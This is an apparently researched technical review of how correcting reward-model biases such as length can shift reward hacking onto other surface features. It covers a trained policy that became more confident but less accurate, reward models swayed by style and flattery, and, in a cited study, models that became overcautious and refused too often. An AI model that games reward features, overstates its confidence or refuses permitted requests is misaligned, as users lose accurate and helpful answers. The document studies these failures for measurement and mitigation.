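A developer who corrects a reward model for length usually checks whether length still predicts the score and whether benchmark accuracy has held up. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction can pass both checks and still make the trained policy worse. Surface features correlate with one another, so a policy that is no longer rewarded for length may show more of another feature that the reward model scores highly, such as a confident tone. They call this reward bias substitution.

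Benchmarks can miss cases where one bias replaces another because their responses are fixed. A policy trained on the corrected scores writes new responses, which may combine length, tone and accuracy differently.

### What can happen after a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome of a correction by imagining two policies trained from the same starting model, one on the original scores and one on the corrected scores. They compare the policies on true reward, meaning the quality the developer wants, and on the average level of each spurious feature that the correction did not target.

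| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A change in another bias counts as substitution whether that bias grows or shrinks. If a length penalty also made answers less flattering but true reward fell, the result would count in the table as harmful substitution, even though no bias had grown.

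Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carried real information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only part of the correction to find out which. If some partial correction works better than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction does, the feature was probably useful.

### Two correlated features

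Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and accuracy with equal weight, and only accuracy matters. Measure each in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. If the three are normally distributed and the penalty for drifting from the starting policy has a weight of 1, training moves the average confidence to

confidence weight + length weight × correlation between length and confidence.

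(This assumes that confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.) The same formula works for accuracy.

Now suppose that longer answers contain more hedging, so length and confidence correlate at −0.5, and that longer answers are somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.3. Training on the original score raises confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and accuracy by 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. Removing length from the score sets its weight to zero, which doubles the rise in confidence to 1 and reduces the gain in accuracy to 1.

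Correcting the reward model's preference for length did not change its weight on confidence. That preference had been keeping confidence down, because long answers hedge, so removing it let confidence rise. If length and confidence were uncorrelated, removing one bias would leave the other unchanged. The common comparison of bias to pressure that must go somewhere is therefore slightly misleading.

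The outcome depends on the correlations in the starting policy's responses. The table compares five starting policies, using the same reward model and the same correction for each.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
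| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

### What a fixed test set can establish

Lamparth and colleagues use four starting policies much like these to prove an impossibility theorem. The reward model, the correction and the test responses are identical in every case, so any statistic computed from them is identical too, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test response. No such statistic can therefore tell success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection in all cases. In the paper's version, length and the second feature correlate positively, so the second bias shrinks in the case labelled substitution. The table above reverses the sign of that correlation so that the second bias grows, as the word "substitution" suggests, and the proof still holds.

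The theorem applies only when the test responses come from a source other than the starting policy, as they do in most reward model benchmarks. If the starting policy generated them and the developer knows the weight of the drift penalty, the developer can estimate what the trained policy would do by giving high-scoring responses more weight. Lamparth and colleagues note that this estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely generates.

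Benchmarks can still be informative despite the theorem, since a statistic that fails in some cases can predict well on average. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models and optimised policies against each. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policies' results was 0.75 with best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with PPO. These correlations are useful for choosing among reward models, but too weak to guarantee that a particular correction worked.

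According to a companion theorem, measuring both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This is close to true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by the changes in true reward and in the other features. The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet in practice, because the developer needs a measure of true reward and a complete list of spurious features, and no feature may duplicate another. Comparing averages can also miss a change that makes half the answers more confident and the other half less. Lamparth and colleagues accept that real measurements can rule out substitution only among the features on the list.

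### A length penalty in training

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the others in the group. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and the scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models in the earlier length tests. The reward included a penalty for length:

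adjusted reward = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens in y) / 100.

They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, each with four random seeds. The trained policies answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, and gave a probability that each answer was right. An LLM judge compared their answers with the reference answers. The table gives averages, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

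| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
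| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |

With the strongest penalty, the policy was more confident, less accurate and worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues also tested whether the penalty made the policy abandon correct answers more often when a user pushed back, and found no clear effect. The original model already abandoned them 65 per cent of the time, which left less room for an increase.

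A plausible mechanism is that dropping a hedge raises the reward model's score and also shortens the response, which reduces any length penalty. Fein and colleagues found that this reward model almost always scores a direct answer above the same answer with a hedge. But Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the reward model favoured confidence among the responses the policy wrote during training, so this remains a hypothesis.

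### Substitution or just overcorrection?

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 with the strongest penalty. The gap grew mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15, while confidence rose by only 0.04. This meets the paper's definition of harmful substitution, because confidence changed and accuracy fell, but nothing shows that the extra confidence caused the errors.

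Shorter answers alone might explain the drops in accuracy. A small model sometimes reaches the right answer by first writing out what it knows, and a policy trained to be brief may skip that step. The unchanged MMLU score doesn't rule this out, because MMLU requires only a single-letter answer. The reported lengths don't settle it either, because they were measured on general prompts, not the trivia questions. One control would be to instruct the unpenalised policy to answer briefly. If its accuracy fell just as much, brevity would be enough to explain the drops.

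Refusals may also have increased. Lamparth and colleagues did not count them but think an increase is unlikely, partly because the judge compares answers with reference answers instead of using the reward model's criteria for quality. That argument is weak because a judge would mark "I don't know" as wrong, so more refusals would lower accuracy.

The size of the penalty also matters. Skywork-Llama-8B had only a weak preference for longer answers to the same prompt, and training without a penalty lengthened responses by 12 tokens, though a cap of 256 tokens may have limited the growth. At λ = 4, responses were close to their original length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance with four seeds. Clear harm appeared only at λ = 8, where responses were 22 tokens shorter than they were originally. The experiment is therefore better evidence about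 the effects of excessive penalties than about the effects of removing a bias.

The experiment also covers only one policy with 3 billion parameters, one reward model and one set of prompts. The wide interval for accuracy at λ = 8, from 0.29 to 0.52, suggests that runs with the same settings differed a lot. A larger model might lose less accuracy by answering briefly, but the experiment didn't test one.

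### A penalty that applies only to correct answers

A separate experiment had milder results. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a co-author trained small reasoning models, including Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems with known answers. Their reward was

reward = accuracy × (1 − α · σ(z)),

where accuracy is 1 or 0, α sets the strength of the penalty, and z measures how long a response is compared with other correct responses to the same problem. A wrong answer earns nothing however short it is, so the policy can't gain by trading accuracy for brevity.

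Accuracy on a recent mathematics competition held up, but other behaviour changed. Qwen3-4B's accuracy at counting spelling mistakes in a long text fell from 94 to 84 per cent over 100 attempts, often because it checked whole paragraphs instead of single words. Three models gave more terse refusals to requests involving fraud or deception. But when a hint changed a model's answer, the model was more likely to write in its reasoning that it had relied on the hint. Shorter reasoning explained only part of this improvement. An LLM judge found no clear change in confident hallucinations on 100 ordinary chat prompts, although a sample of that size could miss a modest change.

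These results support the claim that a length penalty can improve or worsen behaviour it doesn't target. They provide little evidence about whether one reward model bias replaces another, because the training used no reward model, but they suggest that directly checking correctness protects accuracy on the trained task.

### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two length corrections with best-of-N sampling, in which each reward model chose the best of 64 responses by a small Llama model. The first, proposed by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, subtracts a fitted length curve from the scores. The second, from Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction from the activations.

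On AlpacaEval, subtracting the curve reduced the average pooled correlation between length and score, ignoring sign, from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average correlation within prompts, which is what matters for best-of-N, rose slightly from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rates against the choices of the uncorrected reward model, where 50 per cent means no difference.

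| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, curve subtracted | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, curve subtracted (%) | Win rate, direction removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
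| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

Subtracting the curve reversed the sign of the correlation in all three Skywork models. On mathematics problems, it left every model favouring longer solutions, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

Even the within-prompt correlation predicts win rate poorly. Removing the length direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B brought its correlation almost to zero but produced the worst win rate in the table. Subtracting the curve gave Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the strongest preference for short answers, yet its win rate rose. A developer would have to read the chosen responses to judge the result.

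The re-test measured no spurious feature other than length, so it doesn't show that one bias replaced another, and its failures could all be overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues also used one default strength for the length curve instead of tuning it for each reward model. Fein and Lamparth helped develop the method that did better, so the comparison is not fully independent, although they also report that method's failure on AllenAI-Llama-8B.

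### Thirty papers and no certificates

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the re-test above. Another twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out that another bias had replaced the corrected one. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses. None of the 30 provided enough evidence to establish that a correction had succeeded, and none measured how confident the resulting policy was.

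A good correction could easily miss certification, which requires every other spurious feature to stay the same, within the margin of error. Lamparth and colleagues deliberately make no allowance for testing many features at once. If a developer ran independent tests on ten unaffected features at the usual 5 per cent level, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would appear to change. A developer may also reasonably accept a small rise in one bias in exchange for a large gain in quality, though the result would still count as contaminated in the table of outcomes.

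Several corrections held up in training. Lamparth and colleagues report that when Huang and colleagues trained policies with DPO on their corrected rewards, length-controlled win rates rose by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 for Gemma 2 9B. They also report that a length correction by Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) produced shorter responses that human judges preferred 57.5 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Human approval is valuable evidence, but it can't rule out the failure in the TriviaQA experiment, because Hosking and colleagues found that people were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive responses.

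Direct measurements of side effects are rare. Srivastava and colleagues counted refusals of harmless requests when their corrected reward model chose among sampled responses. The refusal rate was 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points higher than with the uncorrected model, which is a small side effect.

### Signs of substitution elsewhere

The clearest precedent comes from image classification, where Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that training a classifier to ignore one labelled shortcut made it rely more on another, unlabelled one. The evidence for language models is more limited. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models with a length penalty and found that quality still declined late in training, as the models became overcautious and refused too often. They illustrated this with examples but did not compare the refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty.

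The reweighted reward model in *Patterning in Practice*, which came to favour refusals of safe requests, is a closer parallel. This could be substitution, in which a preference for refusals replaced the length bias, or overcorrection, in which reweighting removed useful information along with the bias.

Correlations in existing text don't reliably predict which other feature will change when a bias is removed. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. This suggests that a length penalty might encourage sycophancy, but they found no clear increase in their training experiment. That experiment measured whether models gave in to pushback, not whether they endorsed someone's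 conduct, so the penalty may still have affected endorsement.

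## What signal remains once surface features are controlled?

A reward model that measured only length would choose the wrong response whenever the better one was shorter. Pairs in which the better response has the worse presentation are therefore the most direct test of what else a reward model measures.

### Right and wrong answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses Schrödinger's cat to illustrate the problem. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence linking the cat to quantum superposition, and 4.47 when "superposition" was replaced with "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

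RM-Bench, which several of the editing studies used, contains 1,327 prompts. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, both right and wrong, so a reward model can't find the right one by recognising a stronger writer. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and human annotators checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled many solutions and used answer keys and unit tests to pick one right and one wrong. For safety, the right response is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and an answer if it only sounds alarming. GPT-4o produced the three styles described earlier by stripping the Markdown from each detailed response and then summarising the plain text.

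The benchmark compares every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one. The table shows percentage accuracy (50 is chance) for three reward models from 2024, first on Normal comparisons (same style) and then on Hard ones (richer style for the wrong response).

| Task | Skywork-Llama-8B (2024) | InternLM2-7B | Nemotron-340B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.0 → 33.9 | 72.3 → 20.0 | 75.4 → 52.1 |
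| Mathematics | 65.9 → 28.4 | 71.6 → 67.0 | 60.2 → 43.0 |
| Code | 56.9 → 30.7 | 50.0 → 22.8 | 60.5 → 48.5 |
| Safety, should answer | 93.4 → 89.6 | 79.6 → 49.0 | 80.9 → 65.8 |
| Safety, should refuse | 98.8 → 97.2 | 97.8 → 92.3 | 97.7 → 95.9 |

One way to express how much skill survives is to count only the points above chance:

surviving share = (Hard accuracy − 50) / (Normal accuracy − 50).

On harmful requests, these models keep between 88 and 97 per cent of their skill. InternLM2-7B keeps 78 per cent in mathematics, and Nemotron-340B keeps 8 per cent in chat. Otherwise, the models keep none of their skill in chat, mathematics or code. They had little skill in code to lose, since even their Normal accuracy there was only 50 to 61 per cent.

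A reward model can have a Hard accuracy below 50 per cent and still have information about which answer is right. The Skywork model ranked 80 per cent of chat pairs correctly when the styles matched, so its scores often reflected the error, but style affected them more in the Hard pairs. The effect of style also differs between tasks. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the wrong Markdown answers 489, while in code the averages are 503 and 658.

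*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives results for newer reward models, along with the older OffsetBias-RM.

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Surviving share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias-RM | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 30 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 17 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 29 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 52 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 56 |

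Larger models keep more of their skill. Progress since 2024 is harder to judge because the original study reports a Hard accuracy of 50.2 per cent for OffsetBias-RM, while later figures put it at 56.9. The original study weights the four subject areas equally. Weighting its results by number of prompts, which makes safety a third of the total, gives about 57 per cent, so the later figures probably use that method. By the same method, the 2024 Skywork model would score about 51 per cent on Hard comparisons, so the rise to 70.1 is still large.

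The surviving share can also mislead. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that can also be used as a reward model, scored 57.5 per cent on Easy, 67.6 on Normal and 69.4 on Hard. Its surviving share was 110 per cent because it prefers plain responses. A reward model that always chose the plainer response would score 100 per cent on Hard and zero on Easy, so Hard accuracy means little without Easy accuracy.

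### Rewriting pairs that people had judged

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, present JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases, including length, formatting, citations of authorities, emotional tone and flattery. They start from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. For most of the biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash removes the biasing feature from the preferred response and adds it to the other one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares the two rewritten responses, and the researchers keep the pair only if it chooses the same response as the human did originally.

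To separate bias from plain error, Zhou and colleagues mainly measure how many of the pairs that a judge ranked correctly before the rewriting it ranks wrongly afterwards. For Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, this share was 11.4 per cent overall, 15.5 for length, 20.4 for formatting and 3.6 for citations of authorities.

This measure leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to right. The table includes them, so readers can calculate the accuracy after rewriting from the two counts. The reward models were tested on 3,004 pairs and the prompted judges on 4,504, because some tests, such as position, don't apply to reward models.

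| Judge | Accuracy, original pairs (%) | Accuracy, rewritten pairs (%) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 83.0 | 81.5 | 288 | 243 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 81.8 | 384 | 291 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2 | 79.8 | 70.8 | 499 | 230 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 79.3 | 64.0 | 639 | 182 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 47.6 | 1,087 | 118 |

After rewriting, slightly more of Skywork-V2-Llama-8B's verdicts changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.056). The model kept about 95 per cent of its accuracy above chance, compared with 70 per cent for the older Skywork model, 48 per cent for the RB2 model and none for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Many of the changed verdicts may have little to do with the intended bias, since rewriting changes other things too.

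The accuracy on rewritten pairs may be overstated, however. The test excluded any pair on which a bias misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the remaining pairs may be easier than average. This filter removed 42 per cent of the length pairs but only 21 per cent of the emotional-tone pairs.

Zhou and colleagues also trained reward models on pairs in which the losing response had the misleading feature. Compared with ordinary training, this raised a Llama-based model's accuracy from 60.0 to 83.7 per cent on rewritten pairs, where presentation favoured the wrong response, and lowered it from 79.8 to 77.2 per cent on original pairs. The retrained model was more accurate on the rewritten pairs than on the original ones, probably because it had learned to treat the features as signs of a bad response, as earlier reward models could when only the losing response had the feature.

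### Votes for the plainer response

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, use original responses rather than rewritten ones. Their test set, Arena-StyleConflict, comes from about 140,000 votes on Arena. They took English, single-turn conversations without code and kept pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter response and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. They then sampled 1,000 of these pairs.

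The five reward models they tested scored between 20.3 and 50.7 per cent, with an average of 32.8. Chance level is 50, but even a perfect model of voters' preferences could score below that on this test, because the researchers selected the pairs by their outcome.

Suppose one person votes on each of 400 pairs of responses, one longer and one shorter. In 300 of the pairs, 70 per cent of all voters would prefer the longer response, and in the other 100, 70 per cent would prefer the shorter. The shorter response then wins about 90 votes in the first group and 70 in the second, and Arena-StyleConflict keeps those 160 pairs. A reward model that always picks the majority's favourite gets only 70 of them right, or 44 per cent, although it agrees with 70 per cent of all 400 votes. The low scores on Arena-StyleConflict therefore overstate the reward models' bias by an unknown amount.

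### What BiasReducer recovers

BiasReducer changes only the weights w of a reward model's final layer. For each of seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, it estimates a direction C in which activations vary with the feature. The new weights are

w_new = w − λ · [(w · C) / (C · C)] · C.

As with null-space projection, a strength of 1 removes the direction's contribution to the score, and a higher strength reverses it. The researchers choose the λ that changes scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by at most 2 points. For each new test set, the method then combines up to four edits, using the responses and their scores, but not the labels, to select them.

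| Reward model | RM-Bench, Hard (%) | JudgeBiasBench (%) | Arena-StyleConflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 → 66.9 | 73.9 → 75.6 | 22.9 → 39.7 |
| GRM-3B | 48.9 → 54.1 | 70.1 → 78.9 | 36.2 → 43.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 → 55.4 | 63.2 → 76.6 | 20.3 → 56.1 |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3 → 63.9 | 57.8 → 63.7 | 50.7 → 69.6 |
| GRM-8B | 50.9 → 63.9 | 70.1 → 74.7 | 34.1 → 45.2 |

Every score rose, but high accuracy on safety prompts raises the overall RM-Bench figures considerably. Average Hard accuracy rose from 26.1 to 44.8 per cent in chat, from 32.4 to 43.7 in code, from 40.9 to 48.0 in mathematics and from 84.7 to 89.8 in safety. After the edits, the average reward model still did worse than guessing on every task except safety.

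Some of the gains may also come from a new bias against long responses. The better response has the worse presentation in all three tests, so a reward model that penalized length would score well on them. For Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B on Arena-StyleConflict, a single edit with λ = 1 gained 4.0 points. With λ selected by the method, the gain was 16.4 points, and the combined edit for this model used λ = 1.5 for length. Most of the improvement thus seems to come from overcorrection. The 2-point limit on held-out pairs restrains overcorrection, but it doesn't show how the edited models perform when the longer response is better.

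In training with RM-Mistral-7B, the edited scores did produce shorter responses without lowering their rated quality. One policy averaged 285 words with the edited scores and 331 with the original scores, and the other averaged 291 and 318. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the first policy's responses slightly higher with the edited scores and rated the second policy's the same. It judged only 100 prompts, without answer keys, so the result is better evidence about verbosity than about correctness.

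### When length is part of the answer

Treating length purely as a distraction ignores the content that extra words can carry. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the appeal of a response into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and politeness. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured by its conditional entropy, and it usually grows with length.

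In one experiment, GPT-4 answered AlpacaEval prompts under various instructions, then judged these answers against its ordinary ones. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50 per cent. Illogical and toxic answers also lost heavily, though their entropy, a measure of information content, was similar to that of the ordinary answers. Asking for more detail raised both entropy and win rate, and asking for brevity lowered both. GPT-4 therefore seems to reward additional information more than additional words.

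The division between desirability and information is less clear than the formula implies. Entropy doesn't measure whether a fact is useful, so the framework has to count irrelevant detail as low desirability. Counting it as low information would divide the same preferences differently.

Hu and colleagues also asked people to compare the answers with GPT-4's ordinary answers, and then with GPT-4 answers in the same 200-word range. The third instruction below asked for detail, relevance and logic together.

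| Instruction | People's win rate, ordinary reference (%) | People's win rate, similar length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 58.9 |

In all three cases, about half of the distance from 50 per cent remains when lengths are similar. That half is only a rough estimate of what people value apart from length, because the reference answers also changed and a range of 200 words still allows differences in length.

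These results also allow a check on length-controlled win rates, the regression method described earlier. The method estimates how an answer would do at equal length, so its figure of 35.2 per cent for the concise answers is more fairly compared with 29.6 per cent, which makes its error 5.6 points. Hu and colleagues criticise the method by comparing its figure with the 10.8 per cent that people gave those answers, which makes the error 24.4 points. The method does worse on the third instruction, where it gives 49.4 per cent against 58.9, an error of 9.5 points.

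Most of the benefit of preference training remained after lengths were matched. DPO raised the win rates of three TÜLU 2 models by 4.7 to 8.3 points against ordinary references and by 3.2 to 7.0 points against references of similar length, so the models kept 68 to 84 per cent of the gain.

Equal length is not always a fair standard, though, since knowing how much to write is part of answering well. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that a request for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old calls for a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for a short one. They separate quality from length as ODIN does, but then let the prompt decide how much length should count:

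score = quality score + (weight for this prompt) × (length score).

They compared this with an ordinary reward model and two uniform corrections on WebGPT, the dataset of open questions from the early length experiments.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Errors when people preferred the longer response (%) | Errors when people preferred the shorter response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
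| Length-balanced data | 59.1 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| Prompt-dependent length | 63.2 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Both uniform corrections more than doubled the errors on pairs where people preferred the longer response. Bu and colleagues call these pairs length-sensitive, but sorted them by which response won rather than by what the prompt asked for. Any reward model that stops favouring length will make more errors on such pairs, even if the extra length was useless to the person asking. The fall in overall accuracy, which the prompt-dependent model avoided, is stronger evidence that uniform correction discarded something people cared about.

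A further test compared questions from four Reddit forums. People's ratings rose with length more strongly in some forums than in others, and the influence of length on the prompt-dependent model matched these differences more closely than its influence on ODIN did. This supports the idea that the right correction depends on the prompt, but it doesn't establish that the raters were right to favour length.

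### Correctness and taste

Any feature that a test does not control can be mistaken for signal. Among the five unedited reward models, Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B ranked first on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons and on JudgeBiasBench but fourth on Arena-StyleConflict, while InternLM2-7B ranked first on Arena-StyleConflict and last on JudgeBiasBench. Controlling for length and markup also does not remove any values a reward model inherits from its base model, such as a preference for "freedom" over "love".

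The labels matter as much as the controls, because people can share a reward model's biases. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good responses 65 per cent of the time. A reward model that always chooses the longer one will agree with them on 65 per cent of such pairs, while one that ignores length will agree on only 50 per cent, so the biased model will score higher. Collecting more votes would not help, because the bias doesn't average out. Similarly, the crowdworkers who overlooked errors in authoritative responses could not expose a reward model that also favours a confident tone.

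Labels from answer keys and unit tests avoid this problem. On RM-Bench's mathematics and code prompts, the signal that remains when style is equal reflects correctness, and it was weak in the 2024 models. Nemotron-340B scores correctness and verbosity separately, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores for right and wrong solutions overlapped heavily in both subjects. The scores separated clearly only in safety, where a refusal and a harmful answer have very different content.

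Reward models that do better on RM-Bench may also produce better policies. Across several mathematics, code and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench and policy results was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from only four reward models.

Votes on Arena and people's choices between answers of similar length measure taste, which may include correctness where voters can recognise it. Refusals and tone, for example, still predict votes after controlling for length. Taste may be what a developer wants to measure for a story or a birthday message, but a preference between medical answers doesn't show that the preferred one is true, even if it remains after every control for presentation. The best honesty probe in the persona tests had a more specific target than taste, since it usually ranked true answers above false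 ones even when both followed the same prompt.

A reward model can improve on one kind of signal without improving on the other. When Zhou and colleagues retrained their Llama-based reward model to resist surface features, its score on RewardBench rose from 89.4 to 89.9 per cent. On JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong, its score fell from 60.6 to 56.6 per cent, and a Qwen-based model's score fell from 60.9 to 58.3 per cent. Each drop may be due to chance, but testing on RewardBench alone would have missed both.
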